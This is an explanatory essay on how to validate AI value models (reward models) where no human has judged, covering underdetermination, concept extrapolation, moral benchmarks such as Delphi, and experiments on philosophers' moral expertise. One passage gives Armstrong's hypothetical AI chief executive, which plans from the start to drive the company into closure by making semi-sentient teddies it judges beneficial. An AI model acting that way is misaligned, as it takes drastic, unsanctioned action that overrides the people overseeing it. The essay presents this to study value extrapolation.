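# How to Tell Whether an AI Value Model Judges Correctly Where No Human Has Judged

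## Value models and options that nobody has judged

A value model is a learned function that scores or ranks options according to how good they are by human standards. The options may be chatbot replies, medical treatments, business plans or ways of organising a society. People supply a finite set of judgments, and training adjusts the function until its scores match them. The trained function then returns a score for any input, including options that nobody has considered.

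A verdict is the score or ranking that a model or a person gives an option. If people have judged an option, we can check the model's verdict by comparing it with theirs. Otherwise, we need other evidence to tell whether the model is right. Validation means gathering that evidence.

### Training on comparisons

The most studied kind of value model is the reward model, a neural network that developers train on human comparisons and then use to score an AI system's outputs. Judges see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, which most people find easier than giving consistent marks out of ten. To turn these choices into scores, developers usually assume a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of options a and b, the probability that a judge picks a is

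P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = 1 / [1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and four points 98%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, by minimising the sum of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all recorded pairs.

This procedure fits how often judges choose one option over another. Only differences between scores matter, so adding five points to every score changes no probability, and a score of 7 means nothing on its own. The formula also doesn't include the reason for a choice. If judges pick longer answers, the network gets the same training signal whether they value thoroughness or just length. The formula doesn't distinguish disagreement from hesitation either. If 70% of judges always choose one option and 30% always choose the other,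 the gap in scores is about 0.85 points, the same as if every judge chose the first option 70% of the time.

The recorded choices constrain only the scores of options that appear in them. The scores of all other options depend on the network's design and on which patterns training happens to find first.

### The region that people have judged

The evaluated support is the region of options from which judged examples have been drawn. A value model extrapolates when it judges options outside that region. Applying either definition requires a way to tell whether an option is inside the region, which is harder than it looks.

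One way to tell whether an option lies beyond what people have judged is to treat each judged option as a point and take the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. Judging any option outside the hull is extrapolation. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, used this definition to build visual analogy puzzles at graded distances from the region the training data span, so that they could measure how performance changes with distance. *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (2021) objects that this definition can be insufficient for neural networks, which map their inputs into representations of their own. An option may lie far outside the hull in the original description but close to judged options in the network's representation, because the network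 ignores the feature that makes the option new. The paper proposes a counterfactual question instead: what would the output have been if the training data had come from a different environment?

Another difficulty is that every option is new in some respect. Daniel Filan raised this with Stuart Armstrong, who has researched how to extend human values to new situations, in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. For example, the record of Bitcoin transactions is longer today than it has ever been. In principle, one could extend any human preference in the normal way or have it reverse once the record passes a certain length, and past data would fit both. Armstrong agreed that this happens constantly. He answered that human judgment is very clear about which new features are irrelevant, and that nothing in people's other preferences suggests such a reversal.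 That seems right, but it means that deciding which new features put an option outside the evaluated support is partly a value judgment, and a value model with bad values may get it wrong.

### The contentment example

A small example shows what can go wrong. Each option has two features, scored from 0 to 10. Reported contentment, c, is how satisfied people say they are with their lives. Self-direction, s, is how much control people have over their own lives. In every option that anyone has judged so far, c = s. Three value models trained on these judgments all fit them perfectly.

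| Value model | Score | Status quo (c = 6, s = 6) | New option (c = 10, s = 0) | Predicted share of judges choosing the new option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | c | 6 | 10 | 98% |
| B | s | 6 | 0 | 0.2% |
| C | (c + s) / 2 | 6 | 5 | 27% |

Now someone proposes an option in which everyone reports full contentment and nobody directs their own life. Model A scores it 10, above the status quo at 6. Models B and C score it 0 and 5, both below the status quo. The last column shows the results of applying the Bradley-Terry formula to those scores.

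This problem is called underdetermination. Several value models fit all the judged examples but differ elsewhere. Even a million more comparisons between options with c = s would not help, because the three models give the same score to any such option. Other models also fit the judgments. Any weighted average wc + (1 − w)s does, and it gives the new option a score of 10w, so the new option wins whenever w is above 0.6. The judgments contain no information about w. Every other function that returns t when both features equal t fits too, including the lower of the two features and the higher.

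Neither of the new option's values has to be unusual. People may well have judged options with c = 10 and options with s = 0, but they have never judged an option with both. A developer who checks each feature separately will therefore find no unfamiliar values.

In real data, two features rarely match so exactly. A judged option with c = 7 and s = 5 would begin to separate the models, since A scores it above the status quo, B scores it below, and C scores it the same. But to apply that judgment to an option with c = 10 and s = 0, we have to assume that the weights stay the same between the two options.

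The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the general form of the difficulty and calls it the value generalization problem. The values that a person manages to communicate are a subset of all the values that the person has. An AI system can match the whole subset and still be wrong about any outcome outside it. He then argues that the problem is less severe than it looks, because values have a structure. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, since scorpions threaten health and people care about health. In his formula the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value plus the difference that o makes to other things the person values:

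V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

For a consequence x that either happens or does not, his definition of impact reduces to [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)]. A vaccination, for example, gets its value from lowering the risk of flu. The same reasoning applies to unprecedented catastrophes, which people can confidently predict others would hate.

In the contentment example, if people want self-direction only because it tends to make them content, the structure is enough to show that Model A is right, because an option that delivers the contentment directly loses nothing. If people value self-direction for its own sake, the answer depends on r, the intrinsic part, which the formula takes as given. De Font-Reaulx's argument is a good reason to expect that value models can get many unjudged options right, but it leaves open whether they can do so when an option provides one thing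 people value for its own sake without another.

### How familiar features come apart

In the contentment example, two features that had always gone together stop doing so. Armstrong calls this model splintering and has worked on its mathematics in a sequence of posts, *Generalised models*. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer he co-wrote, illustrates it with the definition of death. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to observe and went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The definition changed to brain death, and it will have to change again if doctors learn to rebuild brains.

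The remedy is called concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to the new environment while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept matters to human values, the primer's term is value extrapolation. Franklin and colleagues claim that all human concepts outside mathematics are bundles of correlated features, so any of them can splinter. They mostly assert this rather than prove it, but examples are easy to find. A classifier trained on pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass may learn to distinguish white from green rather than wolves from foxes. One medical classifier seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was actually detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them.

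In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said that the number of ways to extend a concept once it has splintered varies. When physics moved to relativity, the concept of energy could be extended in essentially one way. Temperature has at least two extensions, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of hot or cold. The number also depends on which features stop occurring together. He described a training set in which every image shows the same digit twice, one above the other, either two zeros or two ones. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve of each digit would distinguish the classes equally well, so there are hundreds of features. It becomes clear which division matters only when further images arrive, such as a zero above a one. Even without labels, these images can show that a choice exists, but they leave open which option to choose.

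Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* gives the example of a company that trains an AI chief executive on good and bad business decisions, with the share price as the measure of success. The AI moves the company into making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as companions and personal assistants. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The public dislikes them, the government bans further production and the company closes. As the AI planned from the start, the shareholders now own the only such teddies in existence, which bring them status, listen well and manage their social media accounts with great success.

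Share price and benefit to shareholders used to go together, but that link splinters here, because the plan sends the share price to zero while raising the benefit. Armstrong regards this as unexpected but not morally surprising, since one can try to quantify what the teddies are worth to their owners. The morality of making the teddies also splinters. Few people have thought about it, and existing ideas about pets, servants, human tissue and suffering are relevant but don't settle it. Armstrong designed the case to be neither clearly ideal nor clearly disastrous, and his own reaction was that he needed to think and know more.

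Splintering is a useful description of the problem, but it is not a way to determine which extension is right. Armstrong acknowledged this about his own formalism, which is so general that he can easily write toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. He thinks the difficulty of extending actual human values is far more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

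### Three grades of novelty

Unjudged options differ in how far they lie from anything that people can judge, and this decides which checks are possible.

Many options that nobody has judged are ordinary. For example, nobody may have compared two summaries of a particular meeting, but anyone who attended could do it in a minute. The scorpion in the bedroom is also an ordinary option, as is Armstrong's example of a car in a new colour, which is plainly still a car. Errors on ordinary options are easy to find because there is always somebody who can judge them.

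Other options are unfamiliar but can be described. People have no opinion ready about the teddies, but they can form one after hearing the details, perhaps slowly and with second thoughts. The new option in the contentment example is similar, and most readers will have formed an opinion of it as they read its description.

Options beyond human judgment are those that people either cannot conceive of or cannot judge competently even with help. *Beyond the human training distribution* argues that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, would face a great many such options. Most of the plans open to it would involve concepts that current human minds lack. The contentment example would fall in this grade if self-direction were replaced with a feature for which no human language has a word. The arithmetic would stay the same, but no person could judge the option competently.

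The border between describable options and those beyond judgment is blurred. *Value generalisation theory of change*, a 2026 post by Armstrong, mentions uploads (human minds running on computers), hive-minds and mixtures of humans and language models. Anyone can roughly picture a hive-mind, but it is less clear whether a person can say what consent would mean for one. A description is also always a summary. A list of the expected positions of all future atoms would be accurate but would mean nothing to a reader, so somebody has to decide what to include, for example whether to mention the suffering of insects. The further an option lies from ordinary life, the more the moral judgment depends on that decision, which is one reason a verdict can change with the description.

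The available checks work for different grades of option. Ordinary people or experts can judge new scenarios when the options are ordinary or describable, but not when they can't understand them. If no description could convey an option, people may still be able to judge it after seeing how it turns out. Researchers can also test whether a model's verdicts are consistent with one another, compare several models, or inspect the features inside a network. These checks don't require a human verdict on the option, so researchers can use them at any grade, though a pass without one tells them less. Whether a finite set of tests could ever guarantee the verdicts in a region, either outright or with a stated probability, is a mathematical question.

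### What "correct" could mean

Suppose somebody claims that Model A is wrong about the new option. With no verdict on record, what would make the claim true?

The correct judgment might be what people would say on seeing the option. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how that person would judge it on encountering it, so people can value things they have never thought about. This definition makes correctness a psychological fact, which researchers can sometimes test. But the answer may depend on the encounter. Armstrong noted about the teddies that a person's conclusion may depend on which analogy comes to mind first and on how the person heard of the case. "Encountering" could also mean either reading about the option or living in it. Someone who reads about the new option may recoil from it, while those living in it report a contentment of 10, as the example stipulates.

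A stricter standard is what people would endorse after informed reflection. De Font-Reaulx describes a smoker who values smoking only because of a false belief that it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should go by what the smoker wants or by what the smoker would want with accurate beliefs. Many people would choose the second, but it is hard to say exactly what it requires. *Value generalisation theory of change* argues that the phrase "uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed human" is meaningful but impossible to define formally. A gun to the head is coercion, but social, economic and emotional pressures act on everyone all the time, and people sometimes want an adviser to use them. For example, "do this or your child dies; no time to explain" is a welcome message if it is true. Informing someone reliably means separating key details from irrelevant ones, which already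 depends on the person's values. The post does not conclude that the standard is useless, since some ways of consulting people are clearly terrible and some clearly better than others, even without a definition of the best.

Finally, there might be a fact about which option is better that doesn't depend on what anyone says or would say on reflection. If so, as moral realists think, Model A could be right even if everybody rejected the new option after careful thought. Armstrong told AXRP that he does not believe in a "true essence" of human value waiting to be discovered. He concluded that there is no guarantee either way about whether values can be extended well to strange futures.

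These standards can conflict in real cases. Armstrong counts the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension of a moral concept, though he grants that it seems to contradict what the writers intended. Most of those writers would probably have rejected women's suffrage if someone had described it to them in 1776. A test that compared a value model with their immediate reactions would have penalized the model for correctly supporting women's suffrage.

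Armstrong also argues that values can't be checked against observation the way a weather model can be checked against the weather. He writes in the practical sequel to his post, Armstrong (2026), *Value generalisation Theory of Change: putting it into practice*, that a system with unlimited computation and observation could learn to extend its empirical concepts correctly, but that extending values involves moral choices that observation does not settle. Scientists can also drop a concept that stops being useful, as they dropped vitalism, the theory that a special force animates living things. But nobody can drop "suffering" from an instruction to prevent human suffering, so if that concept stops being useful, somebody has to redefine it.

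If this argument means that values have no ground truth at all, it goes too far for ordinary options that can be described to people. When "correct" means what people would say, a survey can provide the truth to test against. The argument is much stronger when "correct" means what people would conclude on informed reflection, because every experiment must first settle what counts as informed, or when it means matching independent moral facts, because no instrument detects them. It is strongest for options beyond human judgment, where a survey is impossible and none of the three standards can be observed directly.

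People who agree on everyday cases can disagree on novel ones, so it matters whose verdict counts. Two friends may agree on every practical question about staying healthy, yet one would happily exchange a working body for a mechanical one while the other is appalled by the idea. Armstrong points out in the AXRP interview that human rights have been relatively easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is fairly clear, and that some of the biggest fights concern embryos and fetuses, where that line is less clear. In the contentment example, some judges may have the values of Model A and others those of Model B. They make the same choices as long as c = s, so nothing in the training data shows that there are two groups. A reward model that fits those choices perfectly may be right about the new option for some judges and wrong for others.

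## Testing on new scenarios that people can still judge

The most direct check on a value model is to give it scenarios that were not in its training data, ask people about the same scenarios, and compare its verdicts with theirs. This works for ordinary options and unfamiliar ones that somebody can describe.

Researchers write scenarios that differ from the training data in some chosen way. Several people judge each scenario without seeing the model's verdict, and the researchers combine the answers into a label, usually the majority view or the share of people who said yes. They keep the labels from anyone who trains or adjusts the model. Then the model judges the scenarios, and the researchers compare its score with that of a trivial strategy, such as always answering no.

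What a good score means depends mostly on how the scenarios are new.

### Random splits and new combinations

The simplest way to get unseen scenarios is to set aside a random part of the data before training. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, such as driving a friend to the airport. On the held-out examples, Delphi matched the human labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which did not have this training.

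A random split tests the model on new sentences with the same subjects, style and judges. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the examples (at most 1,700 judgments), compared with 93.2% after training on the full set. This suggests that a typical held-out item requires little beyond what the underlying language model had already learned. In the contentment example, a random split would produce more options with c = s, on which Models A, B and C would all score 100%.

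Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple acts. Delphi judges that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. Each part is familiar, and only the combination is new. The added context moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's in every case. When the researchers also counted how far the verdict moved, agreement fell to 74.5%, so in about a quarter of cases the verdict moved too much or too little.

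The public then sent Delphi's online demonstration more than four million queries, according to Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the first paper on Delphi. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes how quickly visitors found embarrassing answers. Delphi called it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Users could also get racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts. The 2025 paper acknowledges that on unusual queries, such as one about committing genocide if it creates jobs, Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make.

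We can't estimate an error rate from these examples, because visitors were looking for mistakes and shared the funniest ones. Even if every public query had resembled the training data, an error rate of 7.2% on four million queries would have produced nearly 290,000 wrong answers. But the examples do show what kind of question the model can get wrong. Questions that weigh a mass atrocity against some benefit were rare in the training data, so they were also rare in a random sample of it, and the 92.8% accuracy contained almost no information about them.

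### Invented rules

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tried to write cases that were unlikely to appear in any training set. Their 148 short scenarios are about whether someone may break a rule. Two of the rules are familiar ones against cutting in line and interfering with other people's property. The researchers invented the third, which bans "cannonballing" (jumping in with a big splash) at a summer camp pool. The rule protects children's artwork from the water in some versions and an art class from the noise in others.

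For each rule, they varied whether breaking it would defeat its purpose, who would gain and who would suffer. When the rule was meant to prevent noise and a child jumped in to escape a bee, 70% of respondents allowed it. When the rule was meant to prevent splashing and a child was too small to make any noise but still made a big splash, 32% allowed it. In the property scenarios, a stranger asks a man named Hank to damage his neighbour's house. 3% approved of breaking all the windows for $100, but 87% approved of painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if the stranger would otherwise kill Hank's son.

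The correct label for 61% of the scenarios is "no", so a model that always answers no is 61% accurate. Delphi was also 61% accurate, and nearly all of its errors came from applying a rule where most people allowed an exception. To expose models that always answer no, the study used a weighted F1 score, which averages one score for each verdict, weighted by how common the verdict is. Each score is higher when the model finds more of that verdict's cases and raises fewer false alarms.

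| Method | All scenarios | Cutting in line | Property | Cannonballing (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 49.4 | 44.9 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Always "no" | 46.0 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| Delphi | 48.5 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 44.3 |
| InstructGPT | 53.9 | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 |
| InstructGPT with guided questions | 64.5 | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 |

The last row shows the researchers' own method, in which InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, answers questions about the rule's purpose and about who gains and loses before giving its verdict. This helped a good deal with cutting in line and much less with the invented rule about cannonballing. Both sets are half "yes" and half "no", so their scores are roughly comparable, but the cannonballing set has only 28 scenarios, and a few answers could change the comparison. On property, the method did no better than always answering "no".

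Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the contrast between Delphi's two results still matters. Delphi matched people on 92.8% of randomly held-out items and did no better than chance when the scenarios varied the reasons for breaking a single rule. Part of the drop may come from the format, since these scenarios average 52 words and Delphi's usual queries are short phrases; even so, nobody could have predicted the second result from the first.

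Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others describe a similar idea in their roadmap for evaluating moral competence, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it, and call for adversarial tests. Okdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* reports one example from the roadmap, in which a man donates sperm to help his son have a child. The case rarely appears in training data and resembles incest, but the moral considerations are different. A model that condemns it in the terms it would use for incest may be reacting to associated words. The researchers also recommend changing one detail at a time, such as the age of the person affected, to see whether the verdict changes when it should.

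### Invented technology

Science fiction seems an obvious source of scenarios beyond present experience. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to list films, novels and other works in which a robot or AI makes a decision, recall the key moments, and propose other things the machine could have done. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers from 824 works. Three people then labelled 264 answers to 51 questions from six works, including *WALL-E*, *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

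All three raters agreed on 189 answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their verdict on 79.4% of these, and on 95.8% when given the best "constitution", a written list of rules to judge by. The fictional machines had acted as the raters wanted in only 21.2% of cases.

The rise to 95.8% is hard to interpret. Without a constitution the model judged whether an answer was desirable, and with one it judged whether the answer broke the rules, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is usually easier. They also tried 182 constitutions on the same answers. The best score will be somewhat too high even if the constitutions are equally good, because some will score well by chance. Hiding the labels from the model doesn't prevent this if researchers choose the constitution by its test score.

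A more basic problem is that invented technology doesn't make a scenario morally new. People can easily say whether a defence computer should launch nuclear missiles at its creators, even though no such machine exists, because the values at stake are familiar and all favour the same answer. A story about a Mars colony that kept contentment and self-direction equal would make Models A, B and C no easier to tell apart. A scenario tests extrapolation of values when it separates things that people care about, even if its setting is ordinary.

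### Leakage into training data

A scenario that researchers believe is new may already be in the training data, perhaps with people's verdicts on it. Language models learn from so much text that this is hard to rule out. The questions in the science-fiction benchmark came from a language model's memory of the stories. The researchers removed the characters' names and added new courses of action, but they say it is unclear whether the results would extend to novel scenarios.

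*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), has more elaborate precautions. Its scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers took 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, after the training cutoff of the GPT models they tested. They had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's typical language, then asked the same model three times whether the retelling seemed to come from the forum. They kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) for which it never said yes.

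Each precaution has a weakness. A cut-off date works only for models whose training data end before it, and any model built since may have been trained on the posts. Rewriting a post changes its wording but keeps the plot. The recognition filter tests only whether one small model can identify the source, so a larger model might still have memorized the verdict, and discarding 93% of the posts probably leaves an unusual selection. Inventing the scenario, as Jin and colleagues did with the pool rule, protects better at first. But they published their scenarios online, so a developer can't assume that a current model's training data exclude them.

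Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is, so it is a more serious worry when a model scores well than when it scores badly. Russo and colleagues found large disagreements between models and people, which remembered verdicts are unlikely to explain.

### When people disagree

The 1,618 dilemmas came with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 each, so Russo and colleagues could compare the share of people who found an action acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that rated it acceptable. If those shares were 70% and 50%, the gap was 0.20. Across all dilemmas, the gap averaged 0.25 for the best single models and 0.22 for a panel of several models. It was small when people nearly all agreed, but grew to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel when people split almost evenly.

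Some of this growth would occur even if a model always gave the majority's verdict, because its gap would be 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. The models in the study did often settle on one verdict in divided cases, usually "acceptable". Chance also adds to the gap. With 32 human judgments and 32 model answers, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would show an average gap of about 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma, compared with 0.04 at 95% agreement. The finding is still a reason for concern about models that express more certainty than the public has, but it doesn't mean that they usually give the minority's verdict.

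Disagreement also limits the score that any model can get. Suppose 60% of a population would say yes to a scenario. If the label is one random person's verdict, no model can match it more than 60% of the time on average. If the label is the majority view of three people, a model that always gives the population's majority view will match it about 65% of the time, because the majority in a small panel often differs from the majority in the population. With 60 people, roughly the number who judged each of Jin and colleagues' scenarios, this rises to about 93%. A score of 65% could be close to the best possible or well below it, and readers need to know how divided the judges were to tell which.

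Researchers can avoid the ceiling by dropping divisive items, as the science-fiction study did in its main results, but Sermanet and colleagues note that this probably favours easy cases. It would remove exactly the scenarios where a new option makes people with similar everyday values disagree. Comparing shares keeps those scenarios, but it tests how well a model predicts a population's answers, and a model can do that perfectly without assessing which side is right.

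It also matters who labels the test scenarios. Delphi's judges were mostly educated, white Americans, and the model rates eating with the left hand in India as normal, though people there regard it as unclean and offensive. If the same group of judges labeled the test, their labels might well contain the same mistake, and the model's wrong answer would be scored as correct.

### Separating the three models

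In the contentment example, one scenario where c and s differ can separate Models A, B and C, which more scenarios with c = s would never do. Researchers could describe the new option, in which everyone reports full contentment and nobody directs their own life, and ask 100 people to choose between it and the status quo. Model A predicts that about 98 would choose the new option, Model B that almost nobody would, and Model C that about 27 would.

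If 98 people choose it, that is strong evidence against Models B and C. A result of 27 is harder to interpret because it fits both Model C and a mixed population in which 27% have the values described by Model A and the rest have those described by Model B. A second question can distinguish these explanations. For an option with c = 10 and s = 3, Model C predicts that 62% will prefer it to the status quo, while the mixed population would produce about 30%. Asking the same people both questions also helps, because in the mixed population mostly the same people would choose the new option both times.

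The first item cannot distinguish Model B from some other models, such as one that scores every option by the lower of its two features. That model and Model B both give the option with c = 10 and s = 0 a score of 0. To tell them apart, researchers need the opposite case, with c = 0 and s = 10. Each well-chosen item eliminates some of the models that fit the earlier judgments, but the remaining ones can still differ on other options.

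The wording of the item can also make the test too easy. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests for relying on prepackaged scenarios that point out the morally important features. The description above does this by stating that nobody directs their own life. A real proposal for a new welfare system with the same effect might run to 200 pages and never mention it. A value model could reject the described option but approve the proposal because the model failed to detect that s = 0.

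### The conceivability ceiling

All of this requires somebody to think of separating contentment from self-direction. The conceivability ceiling is the limit that this requirement places on a test set. The argument for it is short:

1. A test item must be written, or put in some other form that people can take in.
2. Whoever writes it must be able to conceive of the scenario.
3. Whoever judges it must understand the scenario well enough for the verdict to be worth matching.
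4. So every item lies within what its writer can conceive and its judge can understand, and no item samples the options beyond those limits.

Adding more test scenarios doesn't help, because they also come from the range that people can judge. Suppose people can judge 10% of the options that a powerful AI system will have to judge, and the system's value model judges 95% of those correctly. The model's accuracy on all the options could be anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5%, depending on how it does on the 90% that nobody can test.

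The second premise is the weakest. People can understand many things that they would never have thought of. The limits also change over time. Nobody in 1776 could have written a scenario about freezing embryos, but a survey company could write one today. Still, the argument requires only that some options be out of reach when the model has to judge them, even if they come within reach later.

The third premise is stronger, and violations of it are easy to miss because people often answer even when they don't understand a scenario. Their answers may be wrong, but they look like any other label in the test set. When a label is wrong, the test marks a model correct for sharing the judges' misunderstanding and incorrect for avoiding it.

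AI systems already write scenarios, which weakens the second premise. An AI system could go through thousands of combinations of features and find cases like c = 10 and s = 0 that no researcher had considered, and people could judge many of them easily. But somebody still has to supply the verdicts. In the science-fiction study, machine-written answers outnumbered human-labelled ones by about 200 to 1.

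If an AI system does the judging too, its verdicts on options no human has judged also need validating. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls this an "acute bootstrapping problem". The paper generates scenarios across a grid of moral concerns and social settings, then tests whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter. This test checks consistency, and the paper doesn't try to label each response as correct. Panels of specialists could extend what people can judge in some fields, but they have limits too.

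A better reply to the ceiling argument is that performance may follow a trend. Researchers could arrange scenarios by distance from the training data, as Webb and colleagues did with their visual puzzles, then measure accuracy at each distance and extend the curve to distances where people can no longer judge. If accuracy fell from 95% to 92% and then to 89% over two equal steps in distance, a straight line would predict 80% three steps later.

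Results on these scenarios can be extended to ones people can't judge only if novelty means the same thing for both, and if human labels stay reliable up to the limit of what people can judge. Both conditions are hard to establish for values. Delphi's published scores can't show how accuracy changes with novelty, because each measures something different. The 92.8% on random held-out items counts matching labels, the 74.5% on new combinations counts changes in verdict, and the 61% on exceptions to rules comes from a yes-or-no test with different judges.

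Extending the trend also assumes that nothing new starts to matter beyond the last point that people can judge. Suppose the correct score in the contentment example is the average of c and s when s is at least 2, and 0 when s is lower, because a life with almost no self-direction is worthless however content people say they are. Suppose also that people can judge scenarios only down to s = 2. Model C, which always takes the average, would be 100% accurate at every gap between c and s that people could test, so extending the trend would predict 100% accuracy everywhere. But Model C would give a life with c = 10 and s = 0 a score of 5, when the correct score is 0, and would rank it above a life with c = 4 and s = 4.

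## Expert panels as substitute evaluators

Some scenarios are too technical for most people to judge. If a laboratory proposes to grow human embryos for research, most people may not know what an embryo is like at each age or what the experiments could achieve. Researchers could instead ask a panel of trained people and score the value model against the panel's verdicts. These verdicts are better than those of ordinary people only if the panel's members have the expertise the judgment requires.

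On a panel about embryo research, an embryologist can tell the other members when nerve cells first appear. A philosopher may point out that an argument against the research would also condemn some common contraceptives if it worked. Outsiders can partly check both contributions by looking at embryos or going through the steps of the argument. But a panel that supplies labels needs a different ability, expertise in moral verdicts, which means being right about what is better or worse more often than other people who have the same facts. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether anybody has this expertise.

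### Are there moral experts?

The philosopher C. D. Broad held that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the general public lacks. Peter Singer disagreed in his 1972 article "Moral Experts", which he revisited in a later lecture (Singer, 2024). He argued that deciding what to do takes work, because a person has to gather facts, reason from them without mistakes, understand the moral concepts involved and guard against self-interest. Philosophers train in reasoning, study moral concepts and can think about such questions full time, so it would be surprising if they were no better than others at reaching the right answer.

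Expert panels work well for catching errors that come from ignorance or bad reasoning. They are weaker when two people know the same facts, reason without mistakes and start from different values. Training in argument can help them find where they differ, but it is less clear that it helps them determine who is right.

Sarah McGrath pointed out in 2011 that taking a moral verdict on trust seems odd. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* illustrates her point with Melanie, who asks the better-informed Maggie whether eating meat is wrong and adopts her answer without asking for the reasons. The paper considers the case in which Maggie knows no relevant non-moral fact that Melanie doesn't. Many people feel that something is amiss here, though few would object if Melanie took a mechanic's word about her brakes. This is a puzzle for moral realists because, if there are moral facts, some people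 presumably know more of them than others, and deferring to those people should be sensible.

Deferring to others on moral questions may seem suspicious because nobody can identify the experts, since we can check their moral judgments only against other moral judgments. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues instead that deferring to someone no better placed than oneself is suspicious in any subject. If so, deference would be reasonable when the other person is better placed. On either explanation, somebody has to show that an expert panel is better placed than those who defer to it. A developer who uses the panel's verdicts as labels is deferring on behalf of everyone the value model will affect.

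Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects several common objections to moral expertise, including that philosophers disagree too much. He doubts philosophers' moral expertise because moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know how to use. This dependence is a serious problem for unprecedented options, because common sense may provide no definite answer about them, which would leave a theory built on it with little support.

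Philosophers themselves are more confident. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 of them in 96 countries, and the vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, though they differed on what it consists of. They also have a professional stake in the answer. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, claims more modestly that philosophers help people make informed choices by setting out the theoretical advantages and disadvantages of each position, and that people may still disagree about how much weight each deserves. This expertise in argument can improve other people's verdicts without replacing them.

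### Professional philosophers under test

It is hard to test whether philosophers' verdicts are correct, but easier to test whether irrelevant details change them. The best-known experiments use the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody flips a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the boxcar's path. Most people are more willing to flip the switch than to push.

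Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed such cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Order changed the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts, and it also changed which principles the philosophers accepted. One of these was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a death as a means to a good end is worse than causing one as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first and 46% if they had seen Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favoured the same answer, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Among those with a doctorate who specialised or were competent in ethics, it was 62% against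 29%. Everyone had read all the cases before answering this question, so both groups had the same material to reason from.

The follow-up tested experts under more favorable conditions. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They deliberately chose famous cases, and 77% of the philosophers said they already knew about trolley problems and double effect. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the other participants.

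Participants rated flipping the switch at 3.2 on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad) when they saw that case first, and at 4.2 when they saw it second. The difference is 0.62 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. The order affected philosophers about as much as the other participants, and the forced delay made no detectable difference. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift was smaller among the other philosophers, from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

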